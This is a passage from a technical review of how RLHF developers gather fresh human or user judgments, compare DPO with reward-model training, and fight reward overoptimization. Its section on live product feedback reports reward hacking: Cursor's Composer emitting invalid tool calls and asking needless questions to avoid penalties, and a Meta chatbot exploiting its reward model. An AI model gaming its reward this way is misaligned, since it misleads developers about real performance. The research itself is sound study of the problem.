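| The same 100, plus 100 from the new policy | 36% | 64% | 0.08% | 3.64 |
| The same 100, plus 100 more from the starting model | 36% | 63% | 1.2% | 3.62 |

The result in the last row depends on luck, although it looks almost as good as the one above it. There is a 37% chance that the second 100 replies from the starting model include no C, in which case C keeps its 20% share. Even if C appears, one more careless rating would leave the mistake in place. Getting 20 ratings of C from the starting model's replies would take about 2,000 ratings in total.

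New ratings are much less useful when the mistaken rating is too low. Suppose C deserves a 5 but its only rating is a mistaken 2. The new policy then produces C only 0.06% of the time, so the chance that C appears at least once in the next 100 replies is about 6%, compared with 63% for the starting model. Collecting new ratings quickly exposes responses that the reward model overrates, because the policy produces them often, but it can miss a good response whose early rating was too low.

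### A comparison with human judges

Ziegler and colleagues compared fixed and iterative collection of human judgments on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the fixed setting, people judged only the starting model's responses. In the iterative setting, they also judged responses from the policy as it trained, but the total number of labels was the same.

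In the iterative runs, the team collected labels faster at the start. After a fraction $f$ of training, it aimed to have collected a share $1-(1-f)^2$ of the labels it planned to add, which is 75% at the halfway point. If the labelers fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

The labelers then judged the finished policies, with three people voting on each of 1,024 passages, posts or articles.

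| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred iterative feedback | Preferred fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The introduction to the paper gives 71% for the Reddit summaries instead of 64%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

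Iterative feedback made no clear difference on the style tasks, probably because they were easy for the reward model to learn. Policies trained on 5,000 fixed labels did about as well as policies trained on 20,000. Ziegler and colleagues also kept these policies close to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 6 for description and 10 for sentiment, so the starting model's responses were still fairly representative of theirs. In the summarization tasks, they noticed that the policy trained on fixed data often made inaccurate statements.

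The advantage on summaries is less certain than the sample size suggests. With 1,024 articles, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of articles cannot explain a result of 64%. But two training runs with the same settings can produce quite different policies, and repeating a run with human labelers is expensive. On an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, the iterative policy was 3 points better on news articles, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gain may be largely noise. Noise can also be large in their human evaluations, where the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more labels should have helped. The iterative policy's results of 64% and 65% on the two datasets are further from an even split than that, so they are reasonable evidence that iterative feedback helps, but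 they don't show precisely how much.

The better summarizer mostly copied, using whole sentences from the original 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. This made it accurate. The researchers found no false statements in 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of its 30 news summaries, compared with 6 of 30 for the starting model on each dataset. The labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better.

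The labelers had seen the policy's summaries throughout training and could have penalized the copying, but they didn't, partly because the instructions did not tell them to. New judgments correct the reward model where it disagrees with the labelers, so they do not help when the labelers themselves disagree with the developers.

### Why live collection is hard

Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to collect labels during training, partly because the software was complicated. Labeling, reward model training and policy training all had to run together, and a bug in any of them broke the whole process. It was also hard to improve one part at a time, so the team often switched back to fixed data to find a fault.

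The third reason was quality control. Labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy generated the responses, which left little time to check them. By the time the labeling company, Scale AI, identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Scale also mixed in test questions with known answers. These used responses from the starting model, so they looked less like the real questions as the policy changed, and labelers could have learned to spot them. In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated responses from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted as they got used to the policy's new responses.

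Live training can also go badly wrong when nobody is watching. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that the labelers would hate. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training finished. They suggest letting any labeler stop a run, as workers in Toyota's factories can stop the production line.

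### Collecting judgments in batches

Ziegler and colleagues recommended alternating between collecting judgments and training the policy. People judge a large batch of responses, the developers fit a reward model to those judgments, and the policy trains while the reward model stays frozen. People then judge a batch from the new policy. Each batch can take days or weeks, so the developers have time to check the labels, and they can test each part of the system separately. The drawback is that the policy trains for longer on an outdated reward model.

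Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used roughly weekly rounds at Anthropic. They had noticed that reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they thought the reason was a lack of very good responses in the data. A policy trained to get high scores could supply some. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Their comparisons came from three kinds of model:

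| Source of the responses | Comparisons of helpfulness |
|---|---|
| An early model without reinforcement learning | 44,000 |
| The same kind of model, usually with a reward model picking the best of 16 responses | 52,000 |
| Successive policies trained with reinforcement learning, over about five weeks | 22,000 |

In each round, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so the team let crowdworkers talk to several versions at once to keep the data varied.

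The resulting policies were better than earlier ones, but they were also trained on about 20% more data with improved settings. The team therefore ran a fairer test with two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons with identical settings. One used only comparisons from the early model, and the other used about 15,000 from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

This is good evidence that the choice of responses matters, not only their number. It does not isolate the effect of judging the current policy, because a third of the second policy's data came from best-of-16 selection. The crowdworkers also changed over the project and probably got better at the task, so the later comparisons may have been more reliable, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

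Later rounds were also harder to learn from. The final reward model matched 74% of people's choices on responses from the early model, 70% on the best-of-16 responses and 67% on those from the reinforcement learning policies. As responses improve, the differences between them get smaller, so a reward model needs more comparisons to learn them.

For harmful requests, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* response, which kept the conversation going in a bad direction. The data therefore contained examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies, and more rounds would not have solved this problem. Some earlier policies responded to any hint of unhappiness by recommending therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that they should ask people for the best response instead.

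Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million of them, collected while the company trained five successive versions of a chatbot. Labelers wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. The team gathered new comparisons before each round of training because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses from a policy it was not trained on.

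Relying only on fresh data also made the model lose some skills. Up to the third version, the team trained each policy only on the best responses from the version before it, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. From then on, the team included the best responses from all earlier versions and reported that this fixed the problem. Old responses were a poor guide to the current policy's mistakes, but they were still useful examples of skills worth keeping.

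*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of collecting human comparisons and training on them, with harder prompts as the model improved. In each round, the reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far, while DPO, which trained the policy directly, used only the latest batches.

Nie and colleagues continued for longer, building 15 versions of Meta's character chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before its public launch and eight after. Each time, they selected conversations with the latest version, had labelers compare responses, fitted new reward models and trained the next version.

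Meta tested each new release on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbot and 19.4% in how much they used it. The loop therefore achieved Meta's goal, but people can spend more time with a chatbot without benefiting from it.

Even in this loop, the policy generates only the last reply in a stored conversation during reinforcement learning, so the earlier replies come from previous versions. Nie and colleagues keep the difference between those versions and the current policy small by using recent conversations and short development cycles.

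### Products that learn from live reactions

Cursor has shortened each round to a few hours by using its customers' reactions instead of paid labelers. Its Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Training is direct, with no reward model, and follows the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\right]$$

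Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the suggestion (or the decision to show nothing), and $R$ is the reward for the programmer's reaction. The left side is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to increase the average reward. Changing them in this direction makes suggestions with positive rewards more probable and those with negative rewards less probable.

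The average on the right is over suggestions from the current policy. After an update, the reactions already collected are to the previous policy's suggestions, and using them would require the importance weights that make estimates from old logs so imprecise. Cursor instead releases the updated model and collects new reactions.

Jackson and colleagues report that the version of Tab that Cursor released in September 2025 makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. This implies that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79\times1.28=1.01$). The policy mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which helps programmers who find bad suggestions distracting.

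Cursor can complete a full round of training Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, in about five hours, so it can repeat the process several times a day. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs automatic tests before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues found small gains in a live comparison, where the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

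The policy also learned to exploit the reward in two ways:

- Composer uses tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model's instruction to a tool was invalid. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the policy learned to produce invalid instructions, since these never earned a negative reward. Cursor now counts them as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Asking a clarifying question avoided the risk of a bad edit, so the policy asked more questions and edited less. Cursor noticed the falling number of edits and changed the reward.

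Both problems arose with real users' reactions that were only hours old. The mistakes were in the rules that turned reactions into rewards, and new reactions went through the same rules. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product because users trying to get work done will not tolerate it. That makes problems easier to notice, but in both cases the developers still had to change the reward themselves.

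Users may even like what the policy has learned to exploit. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions. A version that put less weight on hearts than the one described earlier still got 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and it used "bye" in 2.0% of its replies. The team did not retrain on the new reactions, but if it had, the extra hearts might well have reinforced the goodbyes.

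*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared training on users' reactions with training on a reward model's scores in a live test of a video recommendation system. Users' reactions increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model, and increased time spent in the app by 0.30%, compared with 0.27%. The advantage is small and may partly reflect limited computing power, because the team had been able to generate fresh recommendations for only 1% of users when it trained with a reward model. Combining the two rewards increased watch time by only 0.12%, so adding a second source of feedback does not always help.

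### Whether overoptimization persists across rounds

In a batched loop, the reward model stays frozen within each round, so the policy can overoptimize against it again in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studies this over four rounds, using a simulated rater with 7 billion parameters instead of people. In each round, the rater compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new reward model to the comparisons and trained a policy on its scores for 6,000 steps. The policy, with 410 million parameters, and the reward models, with 70 or 160 million, were small by current standards.

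In the first round, the policy's true quality, as scored by the simulated rater, collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, quality declined much less at the same divergence, and the reward model's scores were closer to the rater's. But the improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version of the experiment.

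The improvement came partly from newer comparisons, not only from having more of them. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 or so comparisons still worked much better in the fourth round than in the first. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. With small reward models, averaging the scores of models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, but averaging was more competitive with larger models.

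The most reliable option was to restart the policy from the starting model in every round and train it on the new reward model, as Bai and colleagues did. The calculation with replies A, B and C does the same, so C's inflated share in one round does not affect its share in the next.

When the researchers continued from the previous policy instead, it overoptimized in the second round and never recovered. Its responses had become too uniform for further training to improve them much, even with a better reward model. As a compromise, the researchers started each round from a blend of the previous policy's parameters before and after training. This improved results steadily, but it did not catch up with restarting within four rounds and could not fix the worst runs. However, restarting discards useful progress along with the mistakes.

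*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a system that suggests search queries. The team trained the system with a model that predicts users' clicks. When the team updated the click model every round, a measure of click performance on one task rose from 63.05 to 70.50, compared with only 64.08 when the click model stayed fixed. Here, too, the gains ended after about three rounds, and performance on another task fell slightly, from 30.72 to 30.11.

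Gains can continue past three rounds. The fourteenth version of Meta's character chatbot produced the largest gain in how regularly people used it. A real product keeps getting new kinds of conversations, and Nie and colleagues changed their methods along the way, so there was more left to learn than in an experiment with fixed instructions and an unchanging rater.

The same project shows that overoptimization can return after many successful rounds. Before each release, the team checked how often its reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's. This figure was usually between 50% and 65%. For the twelfth version, it jumped to 70.7% on conversations with the public but was only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. When Meta released that version, people used the chatbot 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned to exploit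 the reward model on the kind of conversations it was trained on.

They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. The exact threshold is based on eight public releases and one clear failure, so it may not suit other products. But the check needs no new human judgments, and in this case it would have given a warning before the release.

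## Why fresh responses usually help, and when they do not

Developers with a fixed set of comparisons can train a policy on them directly, or fit a reward model to them and train the policy on fresh responses scored by that model. The second method usually produces the better policy, which is odd because both methods use only the same human judgments.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons and any coverage, the two methods have the same optimal policies if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Since fresh responses usually help in practice, at least one of these assumptions must fail, and researchers disagree about which.

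### The gap and five attempts to explain it

Tang and colleagues measured the gap on four public datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. A simulated rater with 11 billion parameters relabeled all the stored pairs, and its preferences were treated as correct. One policy learned directly from these pairs, while another learned from its own fresh responses, ranked by a separate preference model fitted to the same pairs. The policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters each, and both policies used the same loss, IPO.

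Longer training moves any policy further from the starting model, so the team compared policies at the same KL divergence from it. At a given divergence, the policy trained on fresh responses generally won more often against a fixed opponent, as judged by the simulated rater. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. The team tried many settings for the stored data and only one for the fresh responses, so tuning does not explain the advantage.

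Tang and colleagues tested whether fresh responses help simply because they have better coverage. They saved every labeled pair of responses that the policy generated during training, then trained a new policy on this record. Using the record in its original order repeats the first run step by step. In random order, the new policy sees the same responses and labels, but the responses no longer match what it currently produces. Training on the shuffled record worked little better than training on the original stored pairs. Light shuffling did no harm, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

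The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled record came much closer to matching the fresh responses. The stored pairs' main weakness there may therefore have been poor coverage. However, the shuffled record is not a practical alternative, because it exists only after someone has trained a policy on fresh responses.

The quality of the stored responses did not explain the gap either. The team used the final policy from the fresh-response run to write new pairs, and the simulated rater labeled them. A policy trained on these much better responses was only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that wrote them. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. This resembles the beginning of training on fresh responses, when the policy is still the starting model.

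Another possible explanation was that direct training produces a poor judge of responses. A policy can be used as a judge by checking which of two responses training has made relatively more likely. Directly trained policies reached about 70% accuracy on the stored pairs, while the separate preference models reached 70% to 90%. But among the directly trained policies, those that judged more accurately did not write better responses. The policies trained on fresh responses wrote better responses than the others, even though they agreed with the stored comparisons slightly less than half the time.

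The last two tests changed the loss and the policy size. When the team replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, fresh responses still beat the original stored pairs on most datasets, but the shuffled record worked about as well as fresh responses. So the order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that also make the worse response less likely. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between fresh responses and the shuffled record narrowed considerably on two of three datasets. The gap between fresh responses and the original stored pairs narrowed more slowly. Today's largest models are far bigger, so the shuffling result may not apply to them.

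Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is essential, but this does not explain why a policy would benefit from its own responses when the labels contain no new information.

### Coverage near the starting model and coverage everywhere

DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody has compared, and *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how much harm this can do.

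A small example illustrates their argument. The starting model gives replies A and B 50% of the time each and never gives C. A and B are equally good, so the best policy keeps these probabilities. Another policy gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%. Its DPO loss on comparisons of A and B is the same, because the ratio between them has not changed. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the error in the reward it implies for A and B is also small, at $0.1\times\log(0.45/0.5)$, or about −0.01. But a tenth of its output is a reply that nobody has judged, and its KL divergence from the starting model is infinite.

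A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the starting model produced C once in a billion replies, the divergence would be about 1.7 and the KL penalty only 0.17. The practical harm depends on how bad C is, which the comparisons don't measure.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can be sure of finding a good policy only under *global coverage*. This means that there is a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$, every prompt $x$ and every response $y$,

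$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

For every possible response $y$, some policy always gives $y$, so the starting model has to give $y$ a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ would have to be at least that large.

Training on fresh responses needs only *local coverage*. The same ratio must stay below a constant $C_{\varepsilon}$, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\varepsilon$. The two guarantees are

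$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\left(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{e_{\mathrm{DPO}}}\right),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})=O\left(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{e_{\mathrm{RM}}}\right)$$

where $J$ is the KL-penalized objective with the true reward, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The terms $e_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ and $e_{\mathrm{RM}}$ are the average squared errors of DPO's implied reward and of the reward model on the starting model's responses. $C_{\varepsilon}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

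Local coverage is enough because reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The starting model then has an average reward of at least $-R$ and no penalty, while no policy can have an average reward above $R$. The policy that maximizes the objective therefore has a penalty of at most $2R$, so its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO's implied reward has no such limit, because the logarithm of a probability ratio can be any number.

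The guarantee depends on limiting the scores, which developers often do by clipping or normalizing them. If the reward model could give C an unlimited score, reinforcement learning would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues also point out that $C_{\varepsilon}$ can grow exponentially with $\varepsilon$, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee a good policy.

If uncontrolled drift is the problem, fresh responses should help even without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, a method that trains on stored comparisons with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses. No reward model scores those responses. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on comparisons of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 judge the results.

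| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

These are averages of three runs, and the standard deviations of the win rates reached 2.5 points, so the improvement for the smaller model is less certain. HyPO still did worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model, so controlling drift explains only part of the gap.

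Moving probability to unjudged responses can be useful. Tang and colleagues found that all their policies made the *preferred* stored responses less likely over time, especially the directly trained ones. Song and colleagues explain how this can help with an example of three responses, in which the second is halfway between the first and third in its features. They might be a curt, a polite and a very polite reply, each starting at 33%. If people compare only the first two and choose the polite one, training increases the weight on politeness. The probabilities might become 9%, 24% and 67%, so the polite reply becomes less likely despite winning every comparison, and the very polite reply, which nobody judged, gains the most. This is an improvement if people like the very polite reply best, but a failure if they find it grovelling.

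### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage is the main explanation. They trained two policies with the same DPO loss, settings and number of steps. One learned directly from people's comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the other, the team fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and trained it on the two that the reward model ranked first and last. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained on fresh summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap barely changed when the team used only a fraction of the comparisons.

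Fresh summaries also improved a policy that had already finished DPO training on those comparisons, so the reward model had evidently learned something from the data that the policy had not.

Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. Redundant examples can sometimes make a solution easier to find, as extra numbers do in a Sudoku puzzle, but the policy hardly improved when the team nearly tripled the number of prompts for fresh summaries. To test whether reward models make better use of varied data than policies do, the team repeated the experiment with comparisons of summaries from the starting model alone, labeled by GPT-4o. Fresh summaries still improved the DPO policy.

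Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy needs to know the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model gives a complete summary one score, while a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that could follow it. DPO's implied reward is a sum over these token choices, so DPO has to learn the harder task from the start.

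On this account, training a reward model produces a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Direct training has to search among all policies, including many that fit the stored comparisons but are not the best policy for any simple rule.

Several results fit this account. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than one restricted to a sum over tokens, although both started from the same model and used the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the policy. If judging summaries were as complicated as writing them, the smaller model should have done worse.

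The account also predicts that the gap will vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks:

- In the first, policies wrote two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. Fresh responses improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- In the second, the true reward was the overlap with a human-written summary, as measured by ROUGE-L. A judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can simply write it down. Fresh responses gave no improvement, although another round of DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

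These are good tests because the prediction could easily have failed, but other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so stored comparisons cover them better. And a reward model that can't predict the human-written summary will be bad at scoring overlap with it, so fresh responses can't help much, whichever explanation is right. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their account than against the others.

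*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simplified task in which each response has $d$ features but the true reward depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a reward model can shrink to roughly $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, $k\log d$ is about 92, so the reward model needs about a hundredth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. DPO loses this advantage because it can turn a simple reward into a complicated pattern of probabilities. The proof assumes a fitting method that explicitly looks for a reward with few features, which ordinary neural network training does not do.

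### What the separate reward model contributes

Zhang and colleagues also attribute much of the gap to the separate reward model, and measured its contribution. They trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters on 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and a simulated rater with 7 billion parameters supplied the true preferences. In each of three rounds of iterative DPO, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt in a different third of the set, and the preference model picked the best and worst for training. The preference model learned only from the stored comparisons.

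The team then removed one ingredient at a time. In one version, the policy still wrote fresh responses, but its own implied reward ranked them. Another version, a new method called DP3O, uses the separate preference model but no fresh responses. It replaces DPO's label for each stored pair with a probability:

$$\text{target}=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the rater prefers the response marked as better, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO. At $\alpha=0$, training on a pair with an estimate of 73% moves the policy toward a limited gap between the two responses, whereas training on an ordinary label would keep widening the gap.

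The table shows the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Source of the preferences | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels, or the policy's implied reward for fresh responses | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% (iterative DPO), or 74.3% with probabilities as labels |

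Fresh responses and the separate preference model each helped without the other. When probabilities were used throughout, fresh responses added 6.3 points to DP3O. The separate model added 4.7 points for stored responses and 7.5 for fresh ones. The experiment may overstate the separate model's benefit, however, because the simulated rater's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the preference model also assumed.

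DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, 42% less than the 2.67 hours for iterative DPO, because it didn't require generating and ranking new responses. Ordinary DPO took 0.92 hours. In this experiment, DP3O closed only about half the performance gap between ordinary and iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's. DP3O came closer to iterative DPO in a larger test with the Mistral 7B model, where it needed about half the computing time.

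Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate model learns preferences better, despite starting from the same language model, because it is less able to memorize noise. They trained both kinds of model with the same settings on randomly assigned labels. DPO memorized the random labels almost perfectly and became worse at predicting real ones, while the separate model stayed at chance on both. The separate model's final layer uses about 2,000 weights to turn a whole response into one number, while the policy's final layer has about 103 million weights and contributes to DPO's implied reward at every token.

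This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is simpler than writing, but doesn't depend on it. A reward model could be more accurate just because it has fewer ways to fit errors, even on a task where judging well takes as much knowledge as writing well.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these experiments rule out a single cause, which is different from showing that the cause has no effect.

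| Result | What cannot be the whole explanation |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: a shuffled record of fresh responses worked little better than stored pairs | Better coverage, or labels from a separate model |
| Song and colleagues: unlabeled fresh responses improved DPO | A more accurate reward model |
| Swamy and colleagues: the gap remained with the same loss and the same form of penalty | A different training algorithm |
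| Zhang and colleagues: fresh responses helped even when the policy's implied reward ranked them | The separate reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues: a separate model helped without fresh responses | Fresh responses |

The shuffling result is compatible with the coverage theorems because the shuffled record covers more responses than the original data but still falls far short of global coverage. A policy trained on it can still shift probability to responses outside the record, with nothing to reveal the shift. A policy that trains on its current responses would soon produce any bad responses among these and receive low scores for them, provided the reward model scores them accurately.

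Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy in judging stored pairs is a poor guide to how well it writes. This finding is consistent with a separate model being more accurate, and it does not show that a policy would learn equally well from an accurate and an inaccurate reward model.

Researchers still disagree about the value of sampling. Tang and colleagues consider it fundamental, while Swamy and colleagues point out that one could in principle calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the current policy. For a language model, that calculation would involve an astronomical number of possible responses. Sampling may therefore be necessary in practice even if it adds no information, and the reward model determines how much the policy can gain from it.

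### When stored responses do as well or better

Fresh responses are less useful when the model that scores them is poor. Shi and colleagues work out who wins when a model is too limited to represent what it should learn, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
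| **Policy cannot** | The separate reward model is at least as good | Depends on the case |

When the policy is limited but the reward model is good, reinforcement learning finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards best match the comparisons, and that policy may have a lower average reward. When the reward model is limited but the policy is good, reinforcement learning passes the reward model's errors to the policy, which DPO avoids. A developer who scores a very large policy with a much smaller reward model could have this problem, although Swamy and colleagues' smaller reward models were adequate for summaries.

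Shi and colleagues also analyze an online version of DPO in which fresh responses are labeled according to the true preferences, so it corresponds to iterative feedback. Even these new judgments can't always close the gap when only the policy is limited. When the policy and reward model have the same limits, however, online DPO can beat both other methods.

Noisy labels can make a reward model poor too. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after reversing some of the stored preferences at random:

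| Preferences reversed | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

At 45% noise, the labels contain very little information, and iterative DPO got worse in every round. The preference model picked the best and worst of eight responses almost at random, and the policy then trained on each choice as if it were certain. Stored pairs limited the damage because the same faulty model did not also select which responses to compare. DP3O held up best at both noise levels because the preference model gives probabilities near 50% when it cannot distinguish two responses, and these barely change the policy.

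Fresh responses can also fail to help even when the reward model ranks highly on standard tests. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a language model for European languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model scored them. The researchers then paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. Training on these pairs raised the model's score on a set of Danish tests by about 0.6 points. When the model instead wrote fresh responses throughout training and learned from those, its score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value and fluctuated more.

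The fixed pairs in this experiment came from the starting model, so they were fresh when training began. Tang and colleagues had found that such pairs work best for direct training. The result therefore suggests that one round of the policy's own responses may be enough, but it is weak evidence about comparisons of other models' responses. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott think that continuous training amplified the reward model's biases, because the policy kept adapting to its scores. That is plausible, but the online version also had only 16 responses per prompt to choose from. The researchers tested it on one language and call the result suggestive.

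They also trained EuroLLM on pairs written by a smaller model, Aya 3B. When they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was about 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 for EuroLLM's own responses. The researchers take this as evidence that a policy should learn from its own responses. But the difference is small, and on Danish the smaller model's responses led to a larger gain, 1.7 points compared with 1.1.

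*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers stronger evidence that other models' responses can be good training data. It proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality within a pair even if both responses are worse than its own. The researchers used DPO to train Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of responses from weak models, with the preferred response coming from a model with only 3 billion parameters. The resulting policy averaged 0.4 points higher across a set of benchmarks than the official Tülu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models to produce the preferred responses. In another run, the preferred responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that was worse than Tülu at the math problems in GSM8K. Training on them still raised Tülu's accuracy on those problems by 5.5 points.

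A policy that imitated the weaker model would probably have got worse at math. DPO can avoid this because it uses the preferred response only in relation to the rejected one, so the policy can learn to move toward the better response and past it, as in the example of the polite replies. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that better stored responses do not by themselves produce a better policy. It fits less well with their finding that a larger difference between two responses did not help when both were far from what the starting model would write. Their policies were about a tenth of the size of Tülu 3 and were judged by a simulated rater rather than by benchmarks, and either difference could explain the mismatch. Both Tülu policies learned from stored pairs, so this comparison does not show whether fresh responses would have improved them further.

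## Choosing which responses people should judge

A reward model learns far more from some judgments than from others. Asghari and colleagues describe a prompt that asks whether a comment about watery vegetables is positive or negative. The rater's choice hardly matters if the two responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but if they are "positive" and "Neutral.", it shows which answer the rater considers right. Developers can therefore learn more from the same number of judgments by choosing which pairs people judge, a practice called *active learning*.

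### Measuring what an answer would teach

An obvious rule is to ask about pairs for which the reward model predicts a chance near 50%. But two equally good responses also get 50%, and a rater's choice between those is a coin toss. Developers can separate the two cases by fitting several reward models to the same judgments. Suppose four reward models predict the chance that a rater prefers the first response in each of three pairs:

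| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |
| 3 | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 bits |

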